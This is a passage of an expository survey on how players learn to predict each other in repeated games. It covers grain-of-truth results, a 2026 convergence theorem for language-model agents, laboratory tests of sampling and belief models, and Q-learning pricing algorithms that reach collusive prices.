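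To see why, suppose Ann thinks Bob might play *a*. She knows his payoffs, his conjecture about her, and that he best-responds to it, so *a* must be a best response to his conjecture. The same holds for every action she thinks he might take. So her conjecture, read as a mixed strategy for Bob, is a best response to his conjecture, read as a mixed strategy for Ann. The same argument with the names swapped shows that his conjecture is a best response to hers.

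In Ann and Bob's original game, the conditions hold if each thinks the other will play *a* with probability 0.75. Neither has to randomize, because Aumann and Brandenburger treat a player's mixed strategy as the other player's uncertainty about what that player will do. Ann may have already decided on *a*, as long as Bob does not know it. If both have decided on *a*, each gets 2 instead of the 2.5 they expected, and the theorem still holds. It shows that the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium, which does not mean that either one accurately predicts what the other player does.

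In the level-*k* model, a level-1 Ann and a level-2 Bob are both rational and may both know the payoffs, but Ann does not know Bob's conjecture about her. If she knew he was certain she would play *a*, she would expect him to play *b* instead of the coin toss that level 1 assumes.

With three or more players, Ann and Bob may disagree about what Carol will do, and Ann may think that Bob's and Carol's choices are correlated. Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem for this case therefore assumes that the players' conjectures about one another's choices are common knowledge and that the players share a common prior, so their beliefs differ only because they have different information. Their examples show that the results do not hold under weaker assumptions.

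### Learning to predict

The theorem does not explain how Ann could come to know Bob's conjecture. If they play repeatedly, she can at least learn from his moves. *Rational learning leads to Nash equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who start with a prior over each other's strategies. A strategy is a rule that maps the history of play to the next action. The players update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem and choose a best response to them, taking later rounds into account.

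Their result requires a "grain of truth", meaning that each player's prior must give positive probability to anything that can happen in the actual play. Putting any positive weight on the opponent's true strategy is enough. If every player's prior meets this condition, their forecasts of future play become accurate and, for any ε above zero, play comes to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy.

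The reason is easiest to see when Bob's strategy involves no chance. Suppose Ann gives it a prior probability of 1/1000. Given her own moves, she must give a probability of at least 1/1000 to whatever sequence of moves he makes. Each time he makes a move that she thought had a probability of one half or less, the probability of the whole sequence falls by at least half. This can happen at most nine times, because ten halvings would bring the probability below 1/1000. The argument doesn't determine when these moves will come.

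An example in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows how two learners can both have a grain of truth. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed date or until somebody defects, and will then defect forever. The date may never come. Whatever dates a player thinks likely, the best response is also to cooperate until some date and then defect, so each player's strategy is one that the other considered possible. They either cooperate forever or eventually defect forever.

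### A prior that leaves out tit-for-tat

Suppose Ann's prior covers only constant strategies. She believes that Bob cooperates with the same unknown probability in every round, and that all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Bob in fact plays tit-for-tat. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points and mutual defection gives 0. Ann believes her moves cannot influence Bob, in which case defecting always earns her 1 point more than cooperating, so she defects in every round. Bob cooperates in the first round and then copies her defections.

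After 20 rounds, Ann forecasts a 9% chance that Bob will cooperate, and her forecast keeps falling towards the truth. She updates coherently and best-responds to her belief, but she earns 0 per round from the second round on, while steady cooperation would have earned her 2 per round. She is wrong about what Bob would do if she cooperated, and because she never cooperates, she never sees evidence against that belief. Two players in the equilibrium where both always defect would make the same moves.

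A small change to the prior would help. Suppose Ann gives tit-for-tat a prior probability of 1% and spreads the other 99% over the constant strategies as before. Even if she defects in all of the first ten rounds, she will end up 53% sure that Bob is playing tit-for-tat, which makes cooperation worth trying if she cares about later rounds.

In Ann and Bob's original game, even Ann's forecasts fail if her prior contains only constant strategies. Suppose Bob starts with *a* and then copies Ann's previous move. Ann plays *b* when the probability she gives to Bob playing *a* is above 0.75, and *a* otherwise. She ends up repeating a cycle of six rounds of *a* and two of *b*, and her forecast stays near 0.75, although her last move determines what Bob does next. She averages 2.25 points per round. If she understood Bob's rule, she could average 3.5 by alternating between *a* and *b*.

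### Why a broad prior is hard to have

It is hard to give Ann a prior that covers everything Bob might do, because Bob may be learning too, and a learner's strategy is more complicated than the strategies it is learning about. Ann's prior contained only constant strategies, and her best response to it was a cycle of *a*s and *b*s. If Bob had the same prior, he would be trying to fit a constant rate to her cycle. Suppose both players consider every strategy that depends only on the last ten rounds. A Bayesian with this prior weighs evidence from the whole history, so the best response will generally depend on more than ten rounds. Even a prior over all computer programs doesn't solve the problem, because no program can compute the best response to a belief that averages over all of them.

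Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved a general version of this result. Roughly, suppose that a player who can learn to predict one strategy can also learn to predict variants that are no more complicated, such as the same strategy with its actions relabelled. In many games, the players' best responses are then not among the strategies their opponents can learn to predict. The players who cooperate until a fixed date avoid this problem only because their priors are so narrow that they exclude, for example, tit-for-tat, because it returns to cooperation after a defection.

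Foster and Young (2001) reached a similar conclusion in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* for players who are uncertain about each other's payoffs. In some games where each player tries to outguess the other, perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other, whatever learning rule they use. When Ann acts on a prediction of Bob's behaviour, Bob sees her move and may change what he does, which makes her prediction wrong. No-regret rules avoid these difficulties because they do not need a prior, but they guarantee only low regret, not correct beliefs.

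### Constructions that escape, and what they cost

In 2009, Hutter asked for a large class of strategies that includes those of Bayesian players who consider every strategy in the class possible. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) constructs such a class using reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that determines whether a program's probability of producing a given output is above or below a stated number, even if the program consults the oracle itself. If the probability equals that number, the oracle may answer at random.

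The random answers prevent the circularity from becoming a contradiction. Suppose Ann and Bob both run a program that asks the oracle, "Does this program play *a* with probability above 0.75?" and plays *b* if the answer is yes and *a* if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, it would be wrong, because the program would never play *a*. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would then always play *a*. To be consistent, the oracle must answer yes 25% of the time, so the program plays *a* with probability exactly 0.75. This is the symmetric Nash equilibrium, although neither player set out to randomise.

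The strategies that programs can compute with a reflective oracle include those of Bayesian players whose priors cover all of these strategies. No real computer has such an oracle, and the 2016 paper describes its solution as purely theoretical. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives a class of strategies that a computer can compute in the limit. This means that the computer keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, but in general nobody can tell whether the current answer is final.

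A grain of truth is also not enough when players have to learn the game while playing it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* points out that a Bayesian player may then keep playing badly, much as Ann never tried cooperating. Players can avoid this by using Thompson sampling. They draw one hypothesis at random from their current beliefs, act for a while as if it were true, and then draw again. This leads them to try actions that a strict best-responder would avoid, and they converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium for every ε above zero.

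### A convergence theorem for language-model agents

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, applies these ideas to language models with no special training in games. Kang's "reasonably reasoning" agents must form a prior over their opponents' strategies and update it by Bayes' theorem. After some point, their plans must also be best responses to their own forecasts, up to any small error. Both requirements apply only to the path of play that occurs.

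This restriction comes from Norman (2022), who showed that it avoids Nachbar's impossibility result in many games but not in a class that Norman calls MM*. Whether a game belongs to this class depends on two payoffs for each player. The first is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold the player if the player responds optimally. The second is the highest payoff the player can guarantee by openly committing to one action, if the others then choose best responses to it. A game is MM* if the second payoff is lower than the first for every player. Rock-paper-scissors is MM* because a player who commits to a move loses. Ann's original game is not, because Bob can hold her to 2.5 but she gets 4 by committing to *a*. Kang's theorem assumes that the game is not MM*.

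Kang accepts that language models do not reliably maximise expected payoff and instead treats them as samplers, which draw one opponent strategy from their current belief and best-respond to it, much like Thompson sampling. In the earlier example with two types of Bob, Ann ended up 90% sure that he plays *a* with probability 0.9 rather than 0.3, and her best response was *b*. A sampler with the same belief plays *b* nine times in ten and *a* otherwise. Under that belief, it loses an average of 0.036 points per round compared with always playing *b*. Kang proves that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss never exceeds the probability that two independent draws from the belief differ. That probability is 0.18 here, and it approaches zero as the sampler becomes sure of one strategy.

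For samplers, Kang assumes that each player considers a finite set of strategies the opponent might use, including the one the opponent actually uses. The evidence must also eventually rule out every strategy in the set that would lead the player to choose a different plan. If players also carry out the plans they select, then with probability one, play eventually stays within ε of some ε-Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. The theorem does not establish how long this takes or which equilibrium the players approach. Kang also proves the weaker result that players who only predict the next move and respond to it approach a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game. These players may not find cooperation that depends on future rewards.

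The menu assumption has a large effect. Kang verifies it for a prisoner's dilemma menu of eight strategies. One cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever, and the other seven always defect or follow a fixed cycle. Kang deliberately leaves out always cooperating, because nobody can distinguish it from the first strategy while both players cooperate. If it were on the menu, a sampler would sometimes draw it and respond by defecting, which would trigger permanent defection if the opponent was using the first strategy.

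Kang's proof that the menus are adequate also assumes that the opponent follows a strategy on the menu, but in the experiments the opponent was another sampler. Kang argues that a learner's behaviour is itself a fixed strategy, because its prior and its rules for updating and choosing do not change. This is correct, but for the proof to apply, that strategy would have to be on the menu, which is the difficulty Nachbar identified.

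### What the experiments tested

Kang had two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight language model, play each other in five repeated games. These were the prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game in which the players prefer different outcomes, a game of price promotions between two brands, a game between a helper and a recipient who may shirk, and a game between a buyer and a seller who chooses quality. Every game lasted at least 200 rounds. Kang ran each condition 20 times and scored rounds 190 to 200.

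The model chose its moves in three ways. In the first, it named an action directly, with its reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicted the other player's next move and then chose an action. In the third, which implements the sampler, the model only named the opponent's strategy from a list. Ordinary code then simulated a set of possible strategies against the named strategy and selected the one with the highest payoff.

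The first test counted a move as a success if it fitted either a single-round Nash equilibrium or a chosen cooperative equilibrium. The sampler and the predict-then-act method scored 100% in all five games, while direct choice scored 100% in four and 0% in the seller–buyer game. The test is lenient, since both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count as successes in the prisoner's dilemma.

In the second test, the prompt described a cooperative strategy and told the model to strongly expect the opponent to follow it. Only moves on the strategy's cooperative path counted toward the score. The sampler scored at least 99.5% in every game, and the other two methods scored 0%. A third test hid the payoffs, so players had to learn them from noisy rewards.

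| Game | Sampler, payoffs known | Sampler, payoffs hidden | Better of the other two methods, payoffs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 100% | 78.6% | 0% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 99.5% | 72.7% | 15.0% |
| Promotions | 100% | 75.9% | 3.6% |
| Helper and recipient | 99.5% | 79.1% | 5.0% |
| Seller and buyer | 100% | 75.0% | 10.0% |

These results show that looking ahead matters, since all three methods received the same description of the cooperative strategy. They are weaker evidence about the model's own reasoning, because the prompt supplied the favourable belief and code computed the best response. When payoffs were hidden, code also performed the Bayesian updating about them, using a list of possible payoffs that included the true ones. With known payoffs, a program that always named the suggested strategy, regardless of the history, would probably have scored about as well. Kang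 describes the second test more cautiously, as evidence that agents can follow a cooperative path once they have favourable beliefs.

### Checking the assumptions on an opaque model

Anyone who knows the payoffs can check whether a game is MM*. The grain-of-truth condition is harder to check. A language model gives every possible next word some probability, so its forecasts seldom rule out any finite sequence of moves, but the condition also covers play that goes on forever. Ann's prior over constant strategies gave every finite sequence some probability. For one cooperation followed by *n* defections, that probability was 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)), which shrinks to zero as *n* grows, so her prior gave probability zero to what Bob actually did over the infinite game. No finite set of forecasts can show whether a model's prior has the same defect.

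An observer can test how accurate a model's forecasts are against particular opponents by comparing them with what those opponents do. But the observer can't tell from forecasts of the next move alone whether the model updates its beliefs coherently, because any rule for making such forecasts is consistent with Bayes' theorem under some prior. If Ann keeps forecasting that Bob will play *a* with probability 0.6, whatever he does, she may be ignoring the evidence, or she may have been certain from the start that he plays *a* with that probability.

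A researcher can avoid this problem by specifying the prior, or by asking for forecasts of the same future move at different times. A coherent forecast must equal the average of the forecasts that could replace it after the next observation, weighted by their probabilities. In the example with two types, Ann's first forecast was 0.6. It would rise to 0.75 if he played *a*, which had probability 0.6, and fall to 0.375 if he played *b*, which had probability 0.4, so the weighted average is again 0.6. Kang cites work by Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) that uses this property to test whether language models learn from their prompts as Bayesians would. Passing such a test would show that the forecasts are consistent with one another, but they could still come from a prior that leaves out the opponent's strategy.

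When the opponent is also opaque, a researcher cannot be sure that the menu of candidate strategies includes the opponent's. If every strategy on the menu is deterministic, a single move that a strategy did not predict is enough to rule it out, and if all of them are ruled out, the researcher knows that the opponent's strategy was not on the menu. But a strategy that survives 200 rounds may still fail in the next one, or may differ from the opponent's true strategy only in situations that have not arisen.

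The assumption that players eventually best-respond was easy to check in Kang's sampler because ordinary code chose the plan. If a language model chooses its own moves, a researcher has to compare those moves with the model's forecasts, including forecasts of how the opponent would react to moves the model never makes. The assumption also allows any finite number of early mistakes, so no record of play can refute it.

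## Laboratory tests with people

Experimenters cannot directly observe the procedure a person follows, and the same is true of a trained network. They can compare many people's choices with each model's predictions, or ask people what they expect and check whether their choices fit those expectations.

### Twelve games and five predictions

Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*, compared five models using the choices of 864 students at the University of Bonn. Each student played one of twelve games for 200 rounds, always in the same role, against a randomly chosen member of a small group. The students knew all the payoffs and saw the other player's choice after every round. Each game had two actions per player and only one Nash equilibrium, in which both players randomize between their actions.

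| Player 1's action | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| Down | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

By playing up instead of down, player 1 gains 1 point if player 2 plays left and loses 10 points if player 2 plays right. Player 1 is therefore indifferent between up and down only if player 2 plays left with probability 10/11. Player 2 is indifferent between left and right only if player 1 plays up with probability 1/11.

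When action samplers observe seven opponents, a player 1 chooses up only if all seven played left, because up would lose more against one opponent playing right than it would gain against the other six. A player 2 chooses left only if all seven played down. If *p* is the share of player 1s choosing up and *q* is the share of player 2s choosing left, then *p* = *q*⁷ and *q* = (1 − *p*)⁷, which gives *p* = 0.06 and *q* = 0.66. For payoff sampling, Selten and Chmura used six trials of each action, which fitted their data best.

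The fifth model, impulse balance equilibrium, involves neither beliefs nor trials. After each round, a player sees what the other action would have earned. If it would have earned more, the player has an impulse towards that action, as large as the payoff missed. In equilibrium, the average impulses in the two directions are equal. For player 1, this means

*p*(1 − *q*) × (payoff missed by playing up against right) = (1 − *p*)*q* × (payoff missed by playing down against left).

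The missed payoffs here are 10 and 1. Selten and Chmura first adjust the payoffs so that losses count twice as much as gains. Player 1 can guarantee 9 points by playing down, so they use 9 as the reference level and halve the part of any payoff above it. This changes the missed payoffs to 9.5 and 0.5.

| | Player 1 plays up | Player 2 plays left |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 9% | 91% |
| Quantal response (λ = 1.05) | 4% | 64% |
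| Action sampling (7 observations) | 6% | 66% |
| Payoff sampling (6 trials per action) | 7% | 64% |
| Impulse balance | 7% | 58% |
| Students | 8% | 69% |

Nash equilibrium is accurate for player 1 but not for player 2. Selten and Chmura scored each model by the squared distance between its predictions and the observed frequencies, averaged over the twelve games. Impulse balance ranked first, followed by payoff sampling, action sampling, quantal response and Nash equilibrium. The gap between the first three and the last two was large and statistically significant.

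### The correction

In a comment with the same title, Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011) found errors in these calculations. After they corrected the errors, Nash equilibrium still fitted worst, but the other four models performed about equally well.

The correction makes a large difference to quantal response in the game above. The original prediction of 7% up and 88% left was close to Nash equilibrium and corresponds to a λ of about 8.7. *Stable Sampling Equilibrium in Common Pool Resource Games* (Cárdenas, Mantilla and Sethi, 2015) gives a corrected λ of 1.05, which produces the much better prediction in the table.

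In a reply, Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections but thought Brunner and colleagues had gone too far in treating the four models as equally good. In their new tests, both sampling models fitted significantly better than quantal response over all twelve games, and quantal response never fitted significantly better than any of the other three. Impulse balance fitted better than the sampling models in games where the players' total payoff varied, but worse in constant-sum games, where the total is fixed.

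The two sides also disagreed about loss aversion, which only impulse balance included. Brunner and colleagues found that the other non-Nash models outperformed impulse balance in earlier experiments once those models also included loss aversion. Selten and colleagues replied that this result came from a single game. In their own twelve games, adding loss aversion made both sampling models fit worse and did not significantly change the overall fit of quantal response.

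The best parameter values also varied across the data sets that Brunner and colleagues examined. λ ranged from 0 to 3.62, the number of observations for action sampling from 1 to 12, and the number of trials for payoff sampling from 1 to 6. Selten and colleagues asked what we can learn about behaviour from such models if their parameters vary this much even among the simplest games.

A good fit is also weak evidence of how the students made their choices. In the game above, the predictions of quantal response and action sampling differ by only two percentage points, even though people's mistakes lie in their choices under quantal response and in their beliefs under action sampling. The frequencies also combine many people and rounds, and Selten and Chmura did not claim that any student used the same mixed strategy throughout. Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012), in *Learning in experimental games*,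 therefore tested separately whether learning models reproduce the overall frequencies and whether they predict each person's next move.

The design does allow a sharper test. Selten and Chmura created six of the games from the other six by giving player 1 a bonus whenever player 2 chose right, and player 2 the same bonus whenever player 1 chose up. As in Ann's game, the bonus doesn't change best responses, so Nash equilibrium, quantal response and action sampling all predict the same play with and without it.

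With a bonus of 4 points in the game above, the share of students choosing up rose from 8% to 14%, and the share choosing left fell from 69% to 56%. Payoff sampling predicts the opposite changes, with up falling slightly and left rising to 69%. The bonus increased the share choosing up in five of the six pairs of games, whereas impulse balance predicts an increase in all six. Generosity could also explain the increase, because a player who chooses up gives the other player the bonus. In a pilot game where players could gain by cooperating, students often reported trying to cooperate.

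### Dominated choices in a shared fishery

Dominated actions are another way to tell the models apart, because a player who best-responds to any belief never chooses them. Cárdenas and colleagues looked for dominated actions in common-pool resource games, where each person's use of a resource, such as a fishery, reduces what the others get from it.

In the first of the two data sets, 230 students in groups of five chose how many units to extract, from 1 to 8, in each of ten rounds. A student who extracted *x* units when the group's total was *X* earned 60*x* − 2.5*x*² + 20(40 − *X*) points. Extracting 8 is strictly dominant, but each student earns only 320 points if all five do so, compared with 757.5 if all five extract 1. The students chose 8 only 19% of the time. They extracted an average of 5.2 units in the first five rounds and 5.3 in the last five, so they were not learning to extract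 the maximum.

Payoff sampling can explain this because other people's choices affect a player's payoff far more than a small change in her own. A student gains 2.5 points by extracting 8 units instead of 7, but 20 points for every unit that somebody else leaves. If four other people's choices vary independently by about two units each, as they did within the groups, the payoff from a trial has a standard deviation of about 80 points. A single trial of each action will therefore often make 7 look better than 8, but will seldom make 1 look better than 8, because the true difference between 1 and 8 is 122.5 points.

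The Nash equilibrium is also unstable under sampling. Suppose everybody extracts 8 except one person, who extracts 7. A player who meets that person while trying 7 earns 337.5 points, compared with 320 when she tries 8 against people who all extract 8.

| Units extracted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff sampling | 1.5% | 3.3% | 6.5% | 11.7% | 14.6% | 18.5% | 20.1% | 23.8% |
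| Quantal response | 5.8% | 7.7% | 9.9% | 12.1% | 14.2% | 15.9% | 17.0% | 17.3% |
| Students | 5.9% | 7.1% | 10.4% | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.8% | 14.7% | 18.9% |

Both models correctly predict that people choose dominated actions less often the more those actions reduce their payoff. Action sampling predicts that everybody extracts 8. The level-*k* model allows dominated actions only at level 0, where all actions are equally likely, so it cannot explain why 7 is more common than 1.

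Quantal response fits these students' choices better than payoff sampling, but Cárdenas and colleagues chose its parameter λ to fit those choices. They fitted no parameter for payoff sampling, because they fixed the number of trials at one per action. In the second data set, collected by Ostrom and colleagues, groups of eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a common pool. The best-fitting λ for that data set is 18.2, about 200 times the 0.09 reported for the first. When Cárdenas and colleagues required the same λ in both data sets, the total squared error was 0.078 for quantal response and 0.022 for payoff sampling.

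This comparison is weaker evidence against quantal response than it appears, because λ depends on the unit of payoff. At the Nash equilibrium, each player's payoff is 320 in the first experiment and 0.66 in the second. With a λ suited to payoffs in the hundreds, the model predicts nearly uniform choices when payoffs are below 1, as in the second experiment. Cárdenas and colleagues attribute the difference in λ to the second game's equilibrium lying inside the range of actions instead of at its end, but the units could account for most of it. Payoff sampling avoids the problem, since multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number never changes which action did best.

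Even with a common λ, the models did not differ significantly over the two experiments combined in a test that treated each group as one observation. Quantal response predicted better in the first experiment and payoff sampling in the second.

The students are also unlikely to have followed the sampling procedure literally. Half of those in the first experiment tried at most six of the eight actions in ten rounds, and the students had tables showing how their payoffs depended on their own and others' extraction. Concern for others probably mattered too. When villagers who manage shared resources in daily life played the same game, they extracted only one unit 12% of the time, more than twice as often as the students. The sampling model's error was about four times as large for the villagers as for the students.

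Cárdenas and colleagues extend the argument to public-goods games, in which players can contribute to a shared fund. Sethi had shown that contributing nothing can be unstable in these games. Arifovic and Ledyard instead explain public-goods experiments with a model that combines learning, concern for efficiency, and envy. The model has six free parameters, which makes it hard to compare fairly with sampling.

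### Asking people what they expect

None of these experiments measured beliefs. Nyarko and Schotter (2002) asked players to state theirs in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*. In their main experiment, 28 students played a two-action constant-sum game for 60 rounds, each against the same partner throughout. Before each choice, they wrote down the probability that their partner would play each action.

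Nyarko and Schotter paid for accurate answers using a quadratic scoring rule. A student who gave probability *q* to the action the partner then took earned 10 − 10(1 − *q*)² cents. If she believes that the partner will play red with probability *p* and reports probability *r* for red, her expected loss in cents is 10[*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²], which is smallest when *r* = *p*.

The students' choices were best responses to their stated beliefs almost 75% of the time. Nyarko and Schotter also tried two common substitutes for stated beliefs, the partner's last move and the average of all the partner's past moves. Choices were best responses to these only about 55% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from random choice. Stated beliefs changed much more from round to round than the average of past moves. They predicted the partner's moves slightly less accurately than that average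 under the quadratic rule, but more accurately under other reasonable measures.

In *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets*, Nyarko and Schotter report that a model using students' stated beliefs predicted their choices far better than two other models did. One was reinforcement learning, which repeats actions that paid well, and the other combined reinforcement with belief learning. But the stated-belief model had the advantage of using a new answer from the student in every round.

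Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, found much less consistency between beliefs and actions in 14 one-shot games with three actions per player. Their subjects' stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their actions. In Ann's game, this would be like Ann thinking about Bob's incentives, saying that he will probably play *a*, and then playing *a* herself as if he were tossing a coin. In the 2004 working-paper version, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker rejected the hypothesis that actions and statements came from the same beliefs, even after allowing for noise in both.

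*Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) collects results from these two studies and from work by Rey-Biel, Ivanov, Manski and Neri, Danz and colleagues, and Hyndman and colleagues. It also reports a new experiment with four options. The raw best-response rates are hard to compare because a random choice is more likely to be a best response when there are fewer options. If a share *s* of choices are deliberate best responses and the rest are random picks among *n* options, the observed rate is *s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*. The last column of the table gives *s*.

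| Study | Options | Best responses | Adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manski and Neri | 2 | 89% | 78% |
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% |
| Ivanov | 2 | 57% | 14% |
| Ivanov | 3 | 68% | 52% |
| Rey-Biel, constant-sum games | 3 | 69% | 54% |
| Rey-Biel, other games | 3 | 65% | 48% |
| Danz and colleagues | 3 | 63% | 45% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 28% |
| Hyndman and colleagues | 3 | 66% | 49% |
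| Hyndman and colleagues | 4 | 56% | 41% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68% | 57% |

### Why the rates differ

Difficulty explains only part of the variation. Hyndman and colleagues found less consistency with four options than with three, but Ivanov found more with three than with two. Wolff and Folli point out that a complex game makes it harder to form a belief but gives people no obvious reason to ignore a belief once they have formed it.

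Asking people for their beliefs can also change how they play. In Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's experiment, the best-response rate was 59% when subjects stated their beliefs before choosing and 52% otherwise, although the effects on actions were mostly insignificant. Nyarko and Schotter ran versions of their game without the belief question and found little sign that the question affected play.

Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, did find that asking players for their beliefs had an effect in a repeated game with more lopsided payoffs, but only among players whose own possible payoffs were very unequal. Models of belief learning fit these players' choices better when they were asked for beliefs. Asking for beliefs may therefore make play in such a game more belief-based than it would otherwise be.

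The reports may also be noisy, partly because careful answers earn little extra. Under Nyarko and Schotter's rule, a student who thinks red has a 70% chance expects 7.9 cents from saying so and 7.5 cents from answering 50%. They kept these payments small to discourage students from choosing predictable moves to help each other's forecasts, and they found little sign of students answering 50% to be safe.

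Wolff and Folli propose that people have no single belief to report. In their model, people sample from their beliefs as Kang's agents do, so a person may draw one probability when she acts and another when the experimenter asks for her belief.

Suppose a player choosing between a left and a right box wants to pick a different box from another person. She should choose right if the probability φ that the other person chooses left is above one half. Her initial uncertainty about φ has density 4φ³, with an average of 0.8. A draw from this distribution is below one half only one time in 16, so if she bases her choice and her stated belief on separate draws, they agree 88% of the time. She then sees that three other people chose right. Bayesian updating makes her distribution symmetric around one half, so her choice and stated belief now agree only half the time. The extra information makes her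 less consistent because it contradicts what she expected.

Wolff and Folli developed this model after an unexpected result in their first experiment, in which 55 people played 24 rounds of a four-box version against choices recorded in an earlier study. Before choosing, the participants saw between 0 and 360 of those choices. Wolff and Folli had predicted that more information would increase consistency, but the best-response rate stayed at about 68%. They then found that the information increased consistency when it probably agreed with people's expectations and reduced it when it probably did not.

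Wolff and Folli then tested the model in two new experiments. In one, they asked participants for the same belief again after a seven-second pause, with no new information. People often gave a different answer, and the model predicted when they would. In the other, they also measured how certain participants were and found further evidence that uncertainty lowers best-response rates. The link between uncertainty and inconsistency remained after they accounted for the payoff lost from each mistake. A person who fails to best-respond to her stated belief may therefore have best-responded to a different belief she held a moment earlier. An experimenter who asks for the belief only once cannot detect this.

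## Pricing and trading algorithms in simulations and markets

Researchers can ask people what they expect an opponent to do, but many pricing algorithms do not forecast a rival's next price. Researchers can instead read such an algorithm's whole strategy, stop it from learning, and rerun the same situation with different moves. They have done this most thoroughly with Q-learning.

### How a Q-learner sets a price

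The standard test market comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers with similar products set prices at the same time, round after round, and each unit costs them 1. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round both charge about 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.92. Their demand formula gives these profits per round:

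| Own price | Rival charges 1.47 | Rival charges 1.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 1.92 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

With only these two prices, the market is a prisoner's dilemma. With more prices available, the best one-round reply to 1.92 is 1.66, which earns 0.41.

A Q-learner stores a number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every state *s* and price *a*. In this market, the state is the pair of prices from the previous round. The number estimates the profit from charging *a* now plus all later profits, where each round counts δ times as much as the one before. Suppose the algorithm charges *a* in state *s*, earns π and arrives in state *s*′. It then changes a single entry:

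*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [π + δ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

The maximum is over all prices *a*′ it could charge next, and α sets how fast new experience replaces old.

For example, suppose α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. Both sellers charged 1.92 in the last round, and the algorithm's estimate for charging 1.47 next is 6.40. It tries that price and earns 0.37. The best entry in the state it reaches is 6.00, so the new estimate is 0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × (0.37 + 0.95 × 6.00), or 6.35. The estimate fell because the next state was worth less, even though the price cut earned more than 0.34 in that round. That state may be worth less because the rival retaliates, but the algorithm doesn't represent the reason.

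The algorithm sometimes picks a price at random to learn about prices that look bad. Calvano and colleagues made these random picks rarer over time, until they practically stopped.

### High prices and a forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues allowed 15 prices, which gives 225 states and 3,375 entries to learn. They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting of the learning parameters and stopped each session when neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. In a typical setting, a session took about 850,000 rounds, or 19 months at one price change per minute.

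The algorithms' profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level, depending on the parameters. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the figure was 85%. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

If the high prices came only from poor learning, they should also appear when collusion makes no sense. Calvano and colleagues therefore gave the algorithms no memory of past prices, which makes it impossible to punish a price cut, and found only modest gains. They also made the algorithms less patient by lowering the discount factor δ. At δ = 0.35 the gain dropped to 16%, and rounding the Nash price up to the next available price would alone produce a gain of 12%. At still lower values of δ the gain rose slightly again, which the theory of collusion does not predict.

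Calvano and colleagues then forced one algorithm to cut its price for one round, to its best reply for that round, and let both follow their learned strategies afterwards. The rival cut its price too, and both prices climbed back within about five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the total discounted profit of the algorithm that made it. They concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish deviations and then resume cooperation.

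### Punishment or untested prices

*Learning to Charge More* and other recent work distinguish between genuine and spurious collusion, terms from a later paper by Calvano and colleagues. Collusion is genuine if a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains the high prices, and spurious if the algorithms merely fail to find the profitable price cut. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), the prevailing view is that algorithms which reach high prices without threats must be playing badly, and so are of little interest to firms.

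Spurious collusion can arise because two algorithms learn at the same time. Suppose both have no memory, can charge only 1.47 or 1.92, and tend to change price together. Each algorithm then estimates the profit from a price mostly from rounds in which its rival charged the same price. It estimates a profit of 0.22 at 1.47 and 0.34 at 1.92, so it charges 1.92, although 1.47 earns more whatever the rival charges.

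Payoff samplers make the same kind of comparison, but those that test each action once stop cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. Here cooperation can survive because the rival's prices are correlated with the algorithm's own. Banchio and Mantegazza call this kind of mechanism spontaneous coupling.

The remedy is to compare both prices against the same move by the rival. After each round, the algorithm also updates its estimate for the price it did not charge, using what that price would have earned. It then compares 0.37 with 0.34, or 0.22 with 0.12, depending on the rival's move, and the low price earns more in both cases. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that this change brought prices down to the competitive level when the algorithms were designed to maximise only current profit.

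The algorithms also have to stop experimenting at some point, and the prices they are charging then may persist. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, for any number of firms and any finite list of prices, prices become fixed once experimentation ends. It also gives conditions under which prices above the competitive level persist, and a lower bound on the probability that they emerge.

### An audit of frozen strategies

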